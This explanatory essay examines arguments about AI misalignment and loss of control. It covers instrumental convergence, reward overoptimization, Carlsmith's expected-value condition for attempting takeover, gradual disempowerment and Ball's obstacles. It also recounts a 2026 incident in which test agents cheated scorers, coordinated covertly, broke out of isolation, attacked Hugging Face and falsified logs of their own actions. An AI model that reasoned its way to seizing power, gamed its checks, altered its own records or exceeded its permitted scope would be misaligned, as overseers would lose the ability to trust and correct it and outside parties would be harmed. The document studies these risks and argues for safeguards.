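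### Why very different goals can lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Commonly listed aims include staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving oneself and keeping one's present goals. For example, a system can't count grains of sand or cure cancer if someone has switched it off, and more computers would help it do either.

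Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that these things are useful. A weak system with a strange goal might only do strange things, while a much more capable one might also try to stop people from correcting it.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why a system might keep a goal that everyone else finds absurd. Suppose an AI system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal.

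Bostrom notes exceptions in which an agent might change its goals, either so that others can trust it to keep a bargain or because one of its original goals was to become more compassionate. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maximizing system adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The system agrees because that gets it more paperclips.

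These arguments apply best to systems that look for any effective way to reach their goals. Grace points out that a system can be useful without doing this. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably but never look for new ways to get houses tidied or acquire a bank account to help it do so. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and Grace thinks buyers of AI may feel the same. But someone who wants a system to run a company or design experiments will need more than a list of rules.

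### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, and they accept that a superintelligence would be out of human control. But they deny that the two together show a risk to humanity's existence. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
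3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think the first step of the argument is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two steps, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon also think that one of the argument's steps would be false if "intelligence" had the same meaning throughout. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a mistake. A superintelligence with general intelligence should be able to do the same. If it has only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that it would escape human control. Game-playing programs are already superhuman in this sense, but a chess program has no information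 about anything beyond the board.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would rarely change them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They ask why a superintelligent Go player should be able to work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that killing all humans is bad.

Häggström answers that being able to consider a claim doesn't mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent system would see that. If "bad" has an objective meaning, the system might agree that the killing is bad and still not care. Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are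 objective moral facts, leaves some of these issues unsettled.

Häggström's reply works well for a system with a single, definite final goal. But the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that such a system would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This is consistent, but it makes final goals hard to change partly by definition, so it can't show whether real AI systems have final goals at all. A model trained on human writing might have many half-formed aims, as people do, and Müller and Cannon could be right that such a system would revise them.

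Revising a goal doesn't always improve it. People who think hard about what to do with their lives sometimes join a cult. The argument for risk also works with a single meaning of "intelligence". A system that is very good at finding patterns, reasoning and planning in many fields can think about ethics as well as chemistry, but it is still dangerous if thinking about ethics doesn't reliably give it goals that people can live with. Even Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage.

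### Does pursuing a flawed goal harder make it worse?

Suppose a hospital divides 100 staff hours between treating patients and cleaning. It needs both, so let the real value of a schedule be the treatment hours multiplied by the cleaning hours, divided by 25, for a maximum of 100. An AI system draws up the schedule, but its goal includes only treatment.

| Treatment hours (the system's score) | Cleaning hours | Real value |
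|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 64 |
| 95 | 5 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the hospital starts in the top row, a weak system that manages to move only 30 hours greatly improves it, but a stronger system with the same goal ruins it.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and the AI system's goal leaves some of them out. They give conditions under which pursuing that goal indefinitely makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad, because the system keeps moving resources from the things its goal omits to the things it includes.

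They also show that the person can do better by updating the goal as the work goes on. The hospital's manager could add cleaning to the goal as soon as the floors got dirty. People usually deal with flawed targets this way, but it works only if the system accepts the update. Instrumental convergence suggests that a very capable system might not accept it.

The result depends on the goal leaving something out completely. Grace doubts that AI systems will make this kind of mistake if they learn human values from many examples. An image generator trained on photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose, as a child drawing a face from memory might. In the hospital example, a system whose learned goal included both tasks but gave treatment 60% of the weight would maximize treatment^0.6 × cleaning^0.4. However capable it became, it would settle on 60 hours of treatment and 40 of cleaning, for a real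 value of 96.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens with goals that a system has learned. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will like. Since asking people is expensive, the experiment used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each question, and the smaller reward model picked the best one, a method called best-of-n. The large model's score for the chosen answers, which counts here as the true reward, followed this curve:

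true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, measures how much selection has changed the answers. α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than they would be without selection.

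These values of α and β are only illustrative. With best-of-n, *d* squared is roughly the natural logarithm of *n*, minus 1, so reaching a *d* of 5 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a *d* of only 2.4. Developers can move a model much further from its starting point by training it on the reward directly.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, and that a language model five times as large did not exploit the reward model's mistakes more when trained the same distance from its starting point. On this evidence, the danger comes from how hard a system pursues the flawed goal, and greater capability doesn't necessarily increase that danger.

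Both results are early. One is a theorem about a simple model, and the other used small language models and no real human judges. Later experiments gave mixed results. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different abilities on flawed rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly past a certain level of ability. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) almost eliminated the decline in true reward under best-of-n sampling by combining several reward models and relying more on the lower scores.

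A flawed goal can also have effects outside the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming exercises. The model went on to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises largely prevented the wider misbehavior. Developers can therefore reduce the damage from a flawed goal, but only if they notice the flaw first.

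### When would seizing power pay?

A system with harmful goals may behave well only because misbehaving wouldn't get it what it wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out what an AI system would need before it made sense to try to take over the world. It has to be able to make plans and carry them out. It has to care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful, since a system that only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a year. It also has to expect to get more of what it wants by attempting a takeover than by cooperating.

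A short calculation captures this last condition. Let *C* be the value the system places on cooperating, *S* the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. If success is better than failure, this is more than *C* when:

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If a system values cooperation at 0.8, failure at 0 and success at 1, it does better by making an attempt only when its chance of success is above 80%. A system with a 30% chance cooperates, because an attempt is worth only 0.3 to it, while a system with the same goals and a 95% chance makes the attempt.

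Greater capability can therefore change a system's conduct without changing its goals. Goals that hardly mattered when the system had a 30% chance of success would determine its conduct at 95%. A developer who tested the weaker system would see only good behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that the stronger one was safe.

But the threshold also depends on what the system values, and developers may be able to influence that.

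| Change to the system's values | *C* | *F* | *S* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| It gets more of what it wants by cooperating | 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 97% |
| It minds failure much more | 0.8 | −4 | 1 | 96% |
| It dislikes the methods a takeover needs | 0.8 | 0 | 0.82 | 98% |
| It dislikes those methods more strongly | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | It never pays |

Any one of these changes would make the system with a 95% chance cooperate, but only the last would work for a system with a 99% chance. Carlsmith similarly thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that a system could take over very easily and in many different ways. Under that assumption, even a slight preference for power is dangerous, and a strong dislike of lying wouldn't help much if the system could succeed without lying. Without the assumption, how the system feels about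 failure and how well it does by cooperating matter a great deal.

Smaller steps than a takeover can be worthwhile at a much lower chance of success. Suppose a system could give itself extra permissions, and the worst outcome was that someone revoked them. If cooperation is worth 0.8 to the system, failure 0.75 and success 0.9, it does better by taking the step whenever the chance of success is above one third. Systems might therefore start with minor violations long before a takeover made sense for them, which would at least give people some warning. A system that overestimated its chances might also try too early and fail.

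### Do more capable systems pursue steady goals?

Carlsmith's calculation assumes that a system values a given outcome the same way each time. Some people expect capable systems to become more consistent, because inconsistency is wasteful and the systems would correct it in themselves. Grace isn't sure they would succeed. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to like them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

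Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent AI systems are when they fail. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose you weigh 70 kg. A scale that always shows 72 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A scale that shows 68 half the time and 72 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have the same total error, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

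The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result was that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still less consistent in the attempts with longer reasoning, although those attempts were about as accurate as the others. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected almost every time the researchers asked.

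The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, their consistent errors (bias) shrank much faster than their inconsistent ones (variance), which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

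Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. Their example is an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about people training systems on a badly chosen goal, which the systems then pursue consistently.

### How much does the incoherence result show?

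*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post by the forum user RobertM, objects that error-incoherence is only the share of error due to variance, so a nearly perfect system could count as extremely incoherent. Suppose an early model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and a later one has 0.001 and 0.009. Error-incoherence has risen from 10% to 90%, although the later model makes a tenth of the error and is slightly less random.

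One of the researchers replied that this would still be good news, because the remaining errors would be less likely to form a consistent harmful plan. The team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They have since revised their blog post.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

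The most important limitation is that nearly all the tests have a known right answer. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually lacks knowledge, so the mistake is very weak evidence about its goals. The researchers say that secret pursuit of a harmful goal would show up as bias, since the system would consistently produce an outcome people didn't want. But the bias would appear only if the system acted on the goal during the test. A system waiting for a better chance of success, as in Carlsmith's calculation, would answer correctly and leave no errors to measure.

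Inconsistent systems can also be powerful. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 30, while a system with a capability of 20 that applies 90% would have only 18. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but can do far more.

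Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 on models released earlier that year, and later systems have kept to a task for much longer. In July 2026, for instance, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack of about three days on the AI company Hugging Face. The study is good evidence that 2025 models often failed inconsistently on long tasks, but only weak evidence that much more capable systems will fail the same way.

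### What the assessments of 2026 add

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described it as the best-aligned model the company had released, by nearly every available measure. The card also said that the model probably posed a greater alignment risk than any before it. It compared this to mountain climbing, where an expert guide can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because the expert takes them on much harder climbs.

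One would expect this if harm depends on both a system's influence and the faults in its goals. A model that misbehaves half as often, but does ten times as much damage when it does, causes five times as much harm. However, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and a system that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's models, described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), are more worrying. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. In 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked to and outside its permitted targets, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyberattack filters.

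The increase could be due entirely to Astra's greater ability rather than to worse goals. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, their completion rates would mean that Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. Either way, the more capable model completed more attacks that it wasn't supposed to make.

OpenAI then had a similar problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, it shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision shows that a newer model from a leading company can still fail at something as basic as keeping to its assigned task. It doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor, and one model can't establish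 a trend.

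## Loss of control with and without superior intelligence

OpenAI still had control of GPT-6.1 Astra when the model overstepped its assigned tasks, because the company could decide not to release it. People could lose control of AI systems in at least three ways, which differ greatly in how much they depend on the systems outthinking people.

| Route | What happens | Where the AI side's advantage comes from |
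|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One system far beyond human ability acts before anyone can respond | Better plans and better technology |
| Mass coordination | Many systems of roughly human ability act together | Numbers, speed and shared work |
| Gradual handover | People and institutions give up decisions one at a time, until they can't take them back | Low cost and convenience, then people's dependence |

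If the surplus claim is true, an AI system could not suddenly take over the world by outthinking everyone, because it would plan about as well as a very able person, and very able people don't take over the world alone.

AI systems could coordinate in large numbers without superior intelligence. Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat all of us combined assumes only human-like ability, and a million capable AI workers with a shared goal are formidable even if none of them is a genius. Gradually handing work over to AI requires even less ability. For example, a publisher may replace a good translator with a worse program because the program costs a hundredth as much.

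The routes can also run together, since gradual handover could give a system the resources it would need for a sudden takeover.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that present trends and incentives might be enough to make people lose their influence over the main systems of society, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI is openly hostile.

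Suppose a council lets an AI system decide planning applications. At first, officers check every decision, but they rarely disagree with the system, so the council stops the checks and later cuts the officers' jobs. Then somebody discovers a fault that will cost residents £3 million if it continues. If training people to do the work again costs £1 million for every year since officers stopped doing it, returning to human decisions is worthwhile after two years but not after five. A council that waited five years would be left with the fault unless it could buy another company's system that didn't share it.

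People can depend on a technology without losing control of it. Airlines, for example, couldn't operate without computers, but they can replace a booking system that fails them. The danger is greater when the people harmed by a decision can no longer influence whoever could change it.

Governments and companies have a practical reason to look after people, because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. AI could weaken that reason. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which capable AI spreads through the economy, pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Many systems contribute to this outcome and nobody intends it, so much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's needs.

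*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That loss might itself interrupt progress, because people without wages buy less and may vote for parties that promise to restrict AI. But this protection works only while their votes and purchases still count. A single company also can't do much by keeping its human workers. A bank that keeps its human loan officers while its rivals cut costs may lose its customers.

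Ball takes this route seriously, although he is very doubtful about takeover. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he worried that AI could upset the balance between labour and capital that made capitalism work for workers. He also thinks that, even without any model "going rogue", AI could change society in ways nobody controls.

In his later essay, Ball imagines a future Anthropic model, Claude 10, built into so much infrastructure that life without it is hard to picture. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data that show how dependent people have become. Ball asks how much harder alignment would be in that world and answers that nobody knows.

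People can gradually hand over control to AI systems even if none of the systems is misaligned. Each system might do exactly what its owner wants, while the combined result suits hardly anyone. In that case, the owners' goals matter more than the systems' goals. But the fewer decisions people check, the more a fault in a system's own goals affects what happens.

### Ball's four obstacles to a takeover

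Ball thinks a misaligned AI that tried to take over the world would fail even if nobody had built safeguards against it. It would need capital, as well as knowledge that people hide or that nobody can deduce from first principles. It would also have to deal with complex systems that even a superintelligence can't predict well, and it would keep running into procedures that require human approval. Ball bases his confidence on the combination of these obstacles and doesn't claim that any one of them would stop the AI.

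A long plan is more likely to fail than any one of its steps. If a takeover has ten steps and the system has a 90% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. But a small change in the chance at each step greatly changes that result, as well as the chance of at least one success in five attempts.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten | Chance of at least one success in five independent attempts |
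|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 43% |
| 90% | 35% | 88% |
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

So we can't infer much from the number of obstacles until we know how well the system handles each one. Ball in effect expects figures near the top of the table and his critics expect figures near the bottom, but neither side has measured them.

The table also treats the steps as independent, although the same ability may help with all of them. Suppose a system is equally likely to be an abler one that completes each step 99% of the time or a less able one that completes each step 81% of the time. The abler system would complete all ten steps about 90% of the time and the less able one about 12%, so the overall chance rises from 35% to 51%, even though the average for each step is still 90%. Money can also help with several steps, since a system with plenty of it can buy knowledge and perhaps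 bribe an overseer.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either. A plan that fails because the system misunderstands people will probably fail again for the same reason. With the two possible versions of the system, a single attempt is more likely to work than in the table, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts is lower, at 74% instead of 88%.

More importantly, people may respond to a failed attempt by shutting the system down. Suppose each attempt has a 35% chance of success, and each failure has an 80% chance of leading to permanent shutdown. The chance of success within five attempts then falls from 88% to 40%. A system that weighs its chances, as in Carlsmith's calculation, might therefore wait until it is very likely to succeed the first time.

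*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* rejects Ball's view that people can deal with alignment by making gradual improvements. This may work for current systems, but a sufficiently capable one could prevent anyone from correcting it, and people might not know in advance which system that will be. Stopping earlier attempts to take control doesn't help much if a later one succeeds and nobody can undo it.

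### How Ball's critics answer each obstacle

The same reply addresses the four obstacles in turn. On capital, its first example is ROME, an AI agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the reply, ROME took over idle computers during training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. Another agent, Truth Terminal, came to hold over a million dollars in cryptocurrency after promoting a token on social media.

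These cases show that AI systems can acquire resources, but a million dollars is tiny compared with the cost of a large datacentre. Ball himself suggests a better answer when he tells Wiblin that a power-seeking AI would probably create enormous economic value instead of starting a violent uprising, because corporations have been the most successful conquerors of modern times. He means this as a reason to doubt an uprising, but a system that earned money the way corporations do would have overcome his first obstacle with people's help.

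The system only has to handle complexity better than people do, and this advantage helps it most when it can correct its mistakes along the way.

The reply gives more weight to hidden knowledge, but notes that people often steal secrets. At least eight spies gave the Soviet Union information from the Manhattan Project. Ball's example of a company with hidden knowledge is TSMC, where nine engineers were caught in 2025 after taking more than 1,000 photographs of confidential process diagrams.

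The TSMC case supports both sides, since the engineers got the pictures but were caught. Stolen secrets also take time to use. Even with stolen secrets and excellent physicists, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949. Theft can shorten the work, but an AI system that had to act quickly might not have several years.

According to the reply, people can protect an oversight procedure only if they know what they are dealing with, resist deception and coordinate with each other. In the reply's analogy, relying on people to do this is like expecting a prison to hold someone more capable than all its guards and designers combined. The analogy fits checks that depend on a guard's judgement, but a less intelligent guard can still enforce checks that don't, such as keeping a door locked.

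Ball's obstacles are most convincing against a system that starts with nothing and acts quickly. In the Wiblin interview, he adds that companies would need decades to build AI into physical systems, another good reason to doubt an overnight takeover. The obstacles give much less protection against a gradual handover, because people would remove them voluntarily. In a 2026 survey that the reply cites, 48% of employees admitted putting sensitive company or customer information into chatbots. Owners also provide capital to systems that make money, and cut oversight that seems to slow them down.

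### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents acted together without permission. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

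Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents rarely gave up on them. Instead, they looked for ways to cheat. One agent left a request for help in a shared software store, where others found it, and agents began using the store to exchange messages.

OpenAI invited two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

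Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to work out the correct answers, but they believed that the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they did try to alter records of their own actions, which investigators would also need. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all of which were apparently small tests.

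OpenAI's technical report and its blog post show how many chances people had to stop the agents.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the tests, but they advise that stopping the run isn't necessary |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store, and staff take it offline and tighten access |
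| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board after the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests and connect the agents to Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

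Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The incident also shows that a setback does not always end a series of attempts. The 5 July clean-up removed the agents' first message board, but they had a new one within days.

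The attack had faded before OpenAI knew about it. On 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at about the same time, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access by 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to help detect the intrusion and then to analyse over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers. This supports Grace's point that people will have AI tools too, but it also shows that rules meant to make AI safe can hinder defenders.

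### Was it numbers or superior thought?

The agents' methods depended heavily on there being many of them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and a few ended their runs to send back information about the scorer. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from that information, because its run would have been over.

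The agents also divided up the work. One gave hundreds of assignments to others, which then passed tasks on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator. Once the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in.

But the group didn't act like a single superior mind. It spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. OpenAI describes one agent that recognized it shouldn't harm an outside company and paused. It carried on when another agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline, though that agent had no authority to give permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

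The incident is therefore good evidence against the idea that AI is safe as long as no single system can outthink people. It's weaker evidence that large numbers of agents are enough on their own, because these agents were also very good at finding software flaws that people had missed. Separating the effects of numbers and skill would require giving the same opportunity to the same number of less able agents. Willingness matters too. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was comparable in scale to the internal research model behind most of the activity, but Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of it.

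People were never close to losing control permanently. OpenAI could still switch off the agents, and the two companies ended the intrusion with ordinary measures. They changed passwords and keys, rebuilt machines and stopped the tests. But the agents weren't trying to survive or stay hidden from people. Agents with those goals might have kept quiet after the 27 June alert, when staff were already inclined to let the run continue.

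Outsiders' knowledge has some limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

### What each side would do

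Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means building institutions that can adapt to unforeseen harms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. People can therefore limit the harm at many points between the laboratory and the real world, especially by restricting what AI systems are authorized to do. This advice fits gradual handover well, because someone can refuse or reverse each handover.

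The July incident complicates the claim about deployment. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it caused harm outside the company during a test. Limits on authority therefore have to apply inside laboratories as well. But OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in similar tests when run with the instructions and software setup of its public products. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests fairly ordinary controls can make a large difference.

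Ball opposes pauses and bans. He thinks takeover is too unlikely to justify them, but says he would support a ban if he believed AI could master molecular engineering almost overnight. In his case, at least, the policy disagreement comes mostly from a disagreement about what intelligence can do.

He also objects to acting early because, he tells Wiblin, early rules are hard to undo and might target the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real one is concentrated power. He does support some measures now, including protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to publish how they manage risks. He would apply rules to companies with large research budgets rather than to models that pass some threshold of computing power, and have governments supervise those companies somewhat as they supervise banks.

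Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their position makes sense if the capability gap would be decisive, since people can't learn from a failure they don't survive. According to Ball, Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to bomb datacentres that defy a global ban. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* proposes a less drastic step, stopping the race until people can pursue advanced AI responsibly, with more alignment research and international agreements.

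A halt would help most against sudden takeover, because a system capable of it would not be built. It would help less against mass coordination, since agents like the July ones already exist and companies can run more copies of them. It would help least against gradual handover, because a council can become dependent on existing planning software.

People can still support a temporary pause without accepting the whole argument. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release while it tested its security. Someone who thinks extra intelligence adds little power could support this pause, because the models had already escaped from their test environment.

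### Measures that make sense on both views

Several measures would help whether the danger comes from superior intelligence, the number of AI systems or careless delegation. Narayanan and Kapoor think finding common ground on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs, and doubt that governments could manage radical measures if they can't manage the relatively easy ones.

The most obvious precaution is to use several safeguards that don't share a weakness. Ball tells Wiblin that governments usually deal with catastrophic risks through a series of 95% solutions, not a perfect one. This works much less well if the safeguards fail together. If each safeguard stops 95% of attempts, two independent ones would let through one in 400, but two that rely on the same password might let through as many as one in 20. OpenAI's technical report also calls for overlapping, independent controls to prevent,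 detect and limit attacks. A very capable system would be better at finding shared weaknesses, which makes independence more valuable if the capability-gap argument is right.

Companies also need to decide in advance who may stop a system, and when. In June, staff investigated an alert, found the cause and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but pausing an internal test usually just delays it, which does little harm compared with an attack on another company.

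A rule like that is much harder to follow in a hospital or on an electricity grid, where stopping the system could itself hurt people. An organization that relies on AI there needs a way to keep working without it. It could keep enough trained staff to run the service by hand and have them do so for a day every few months. This would cost money and look wasteful as long as nothing went wrong, but managers would find out whether they could still switch the system off, and would have time to hire people if they couldn't.
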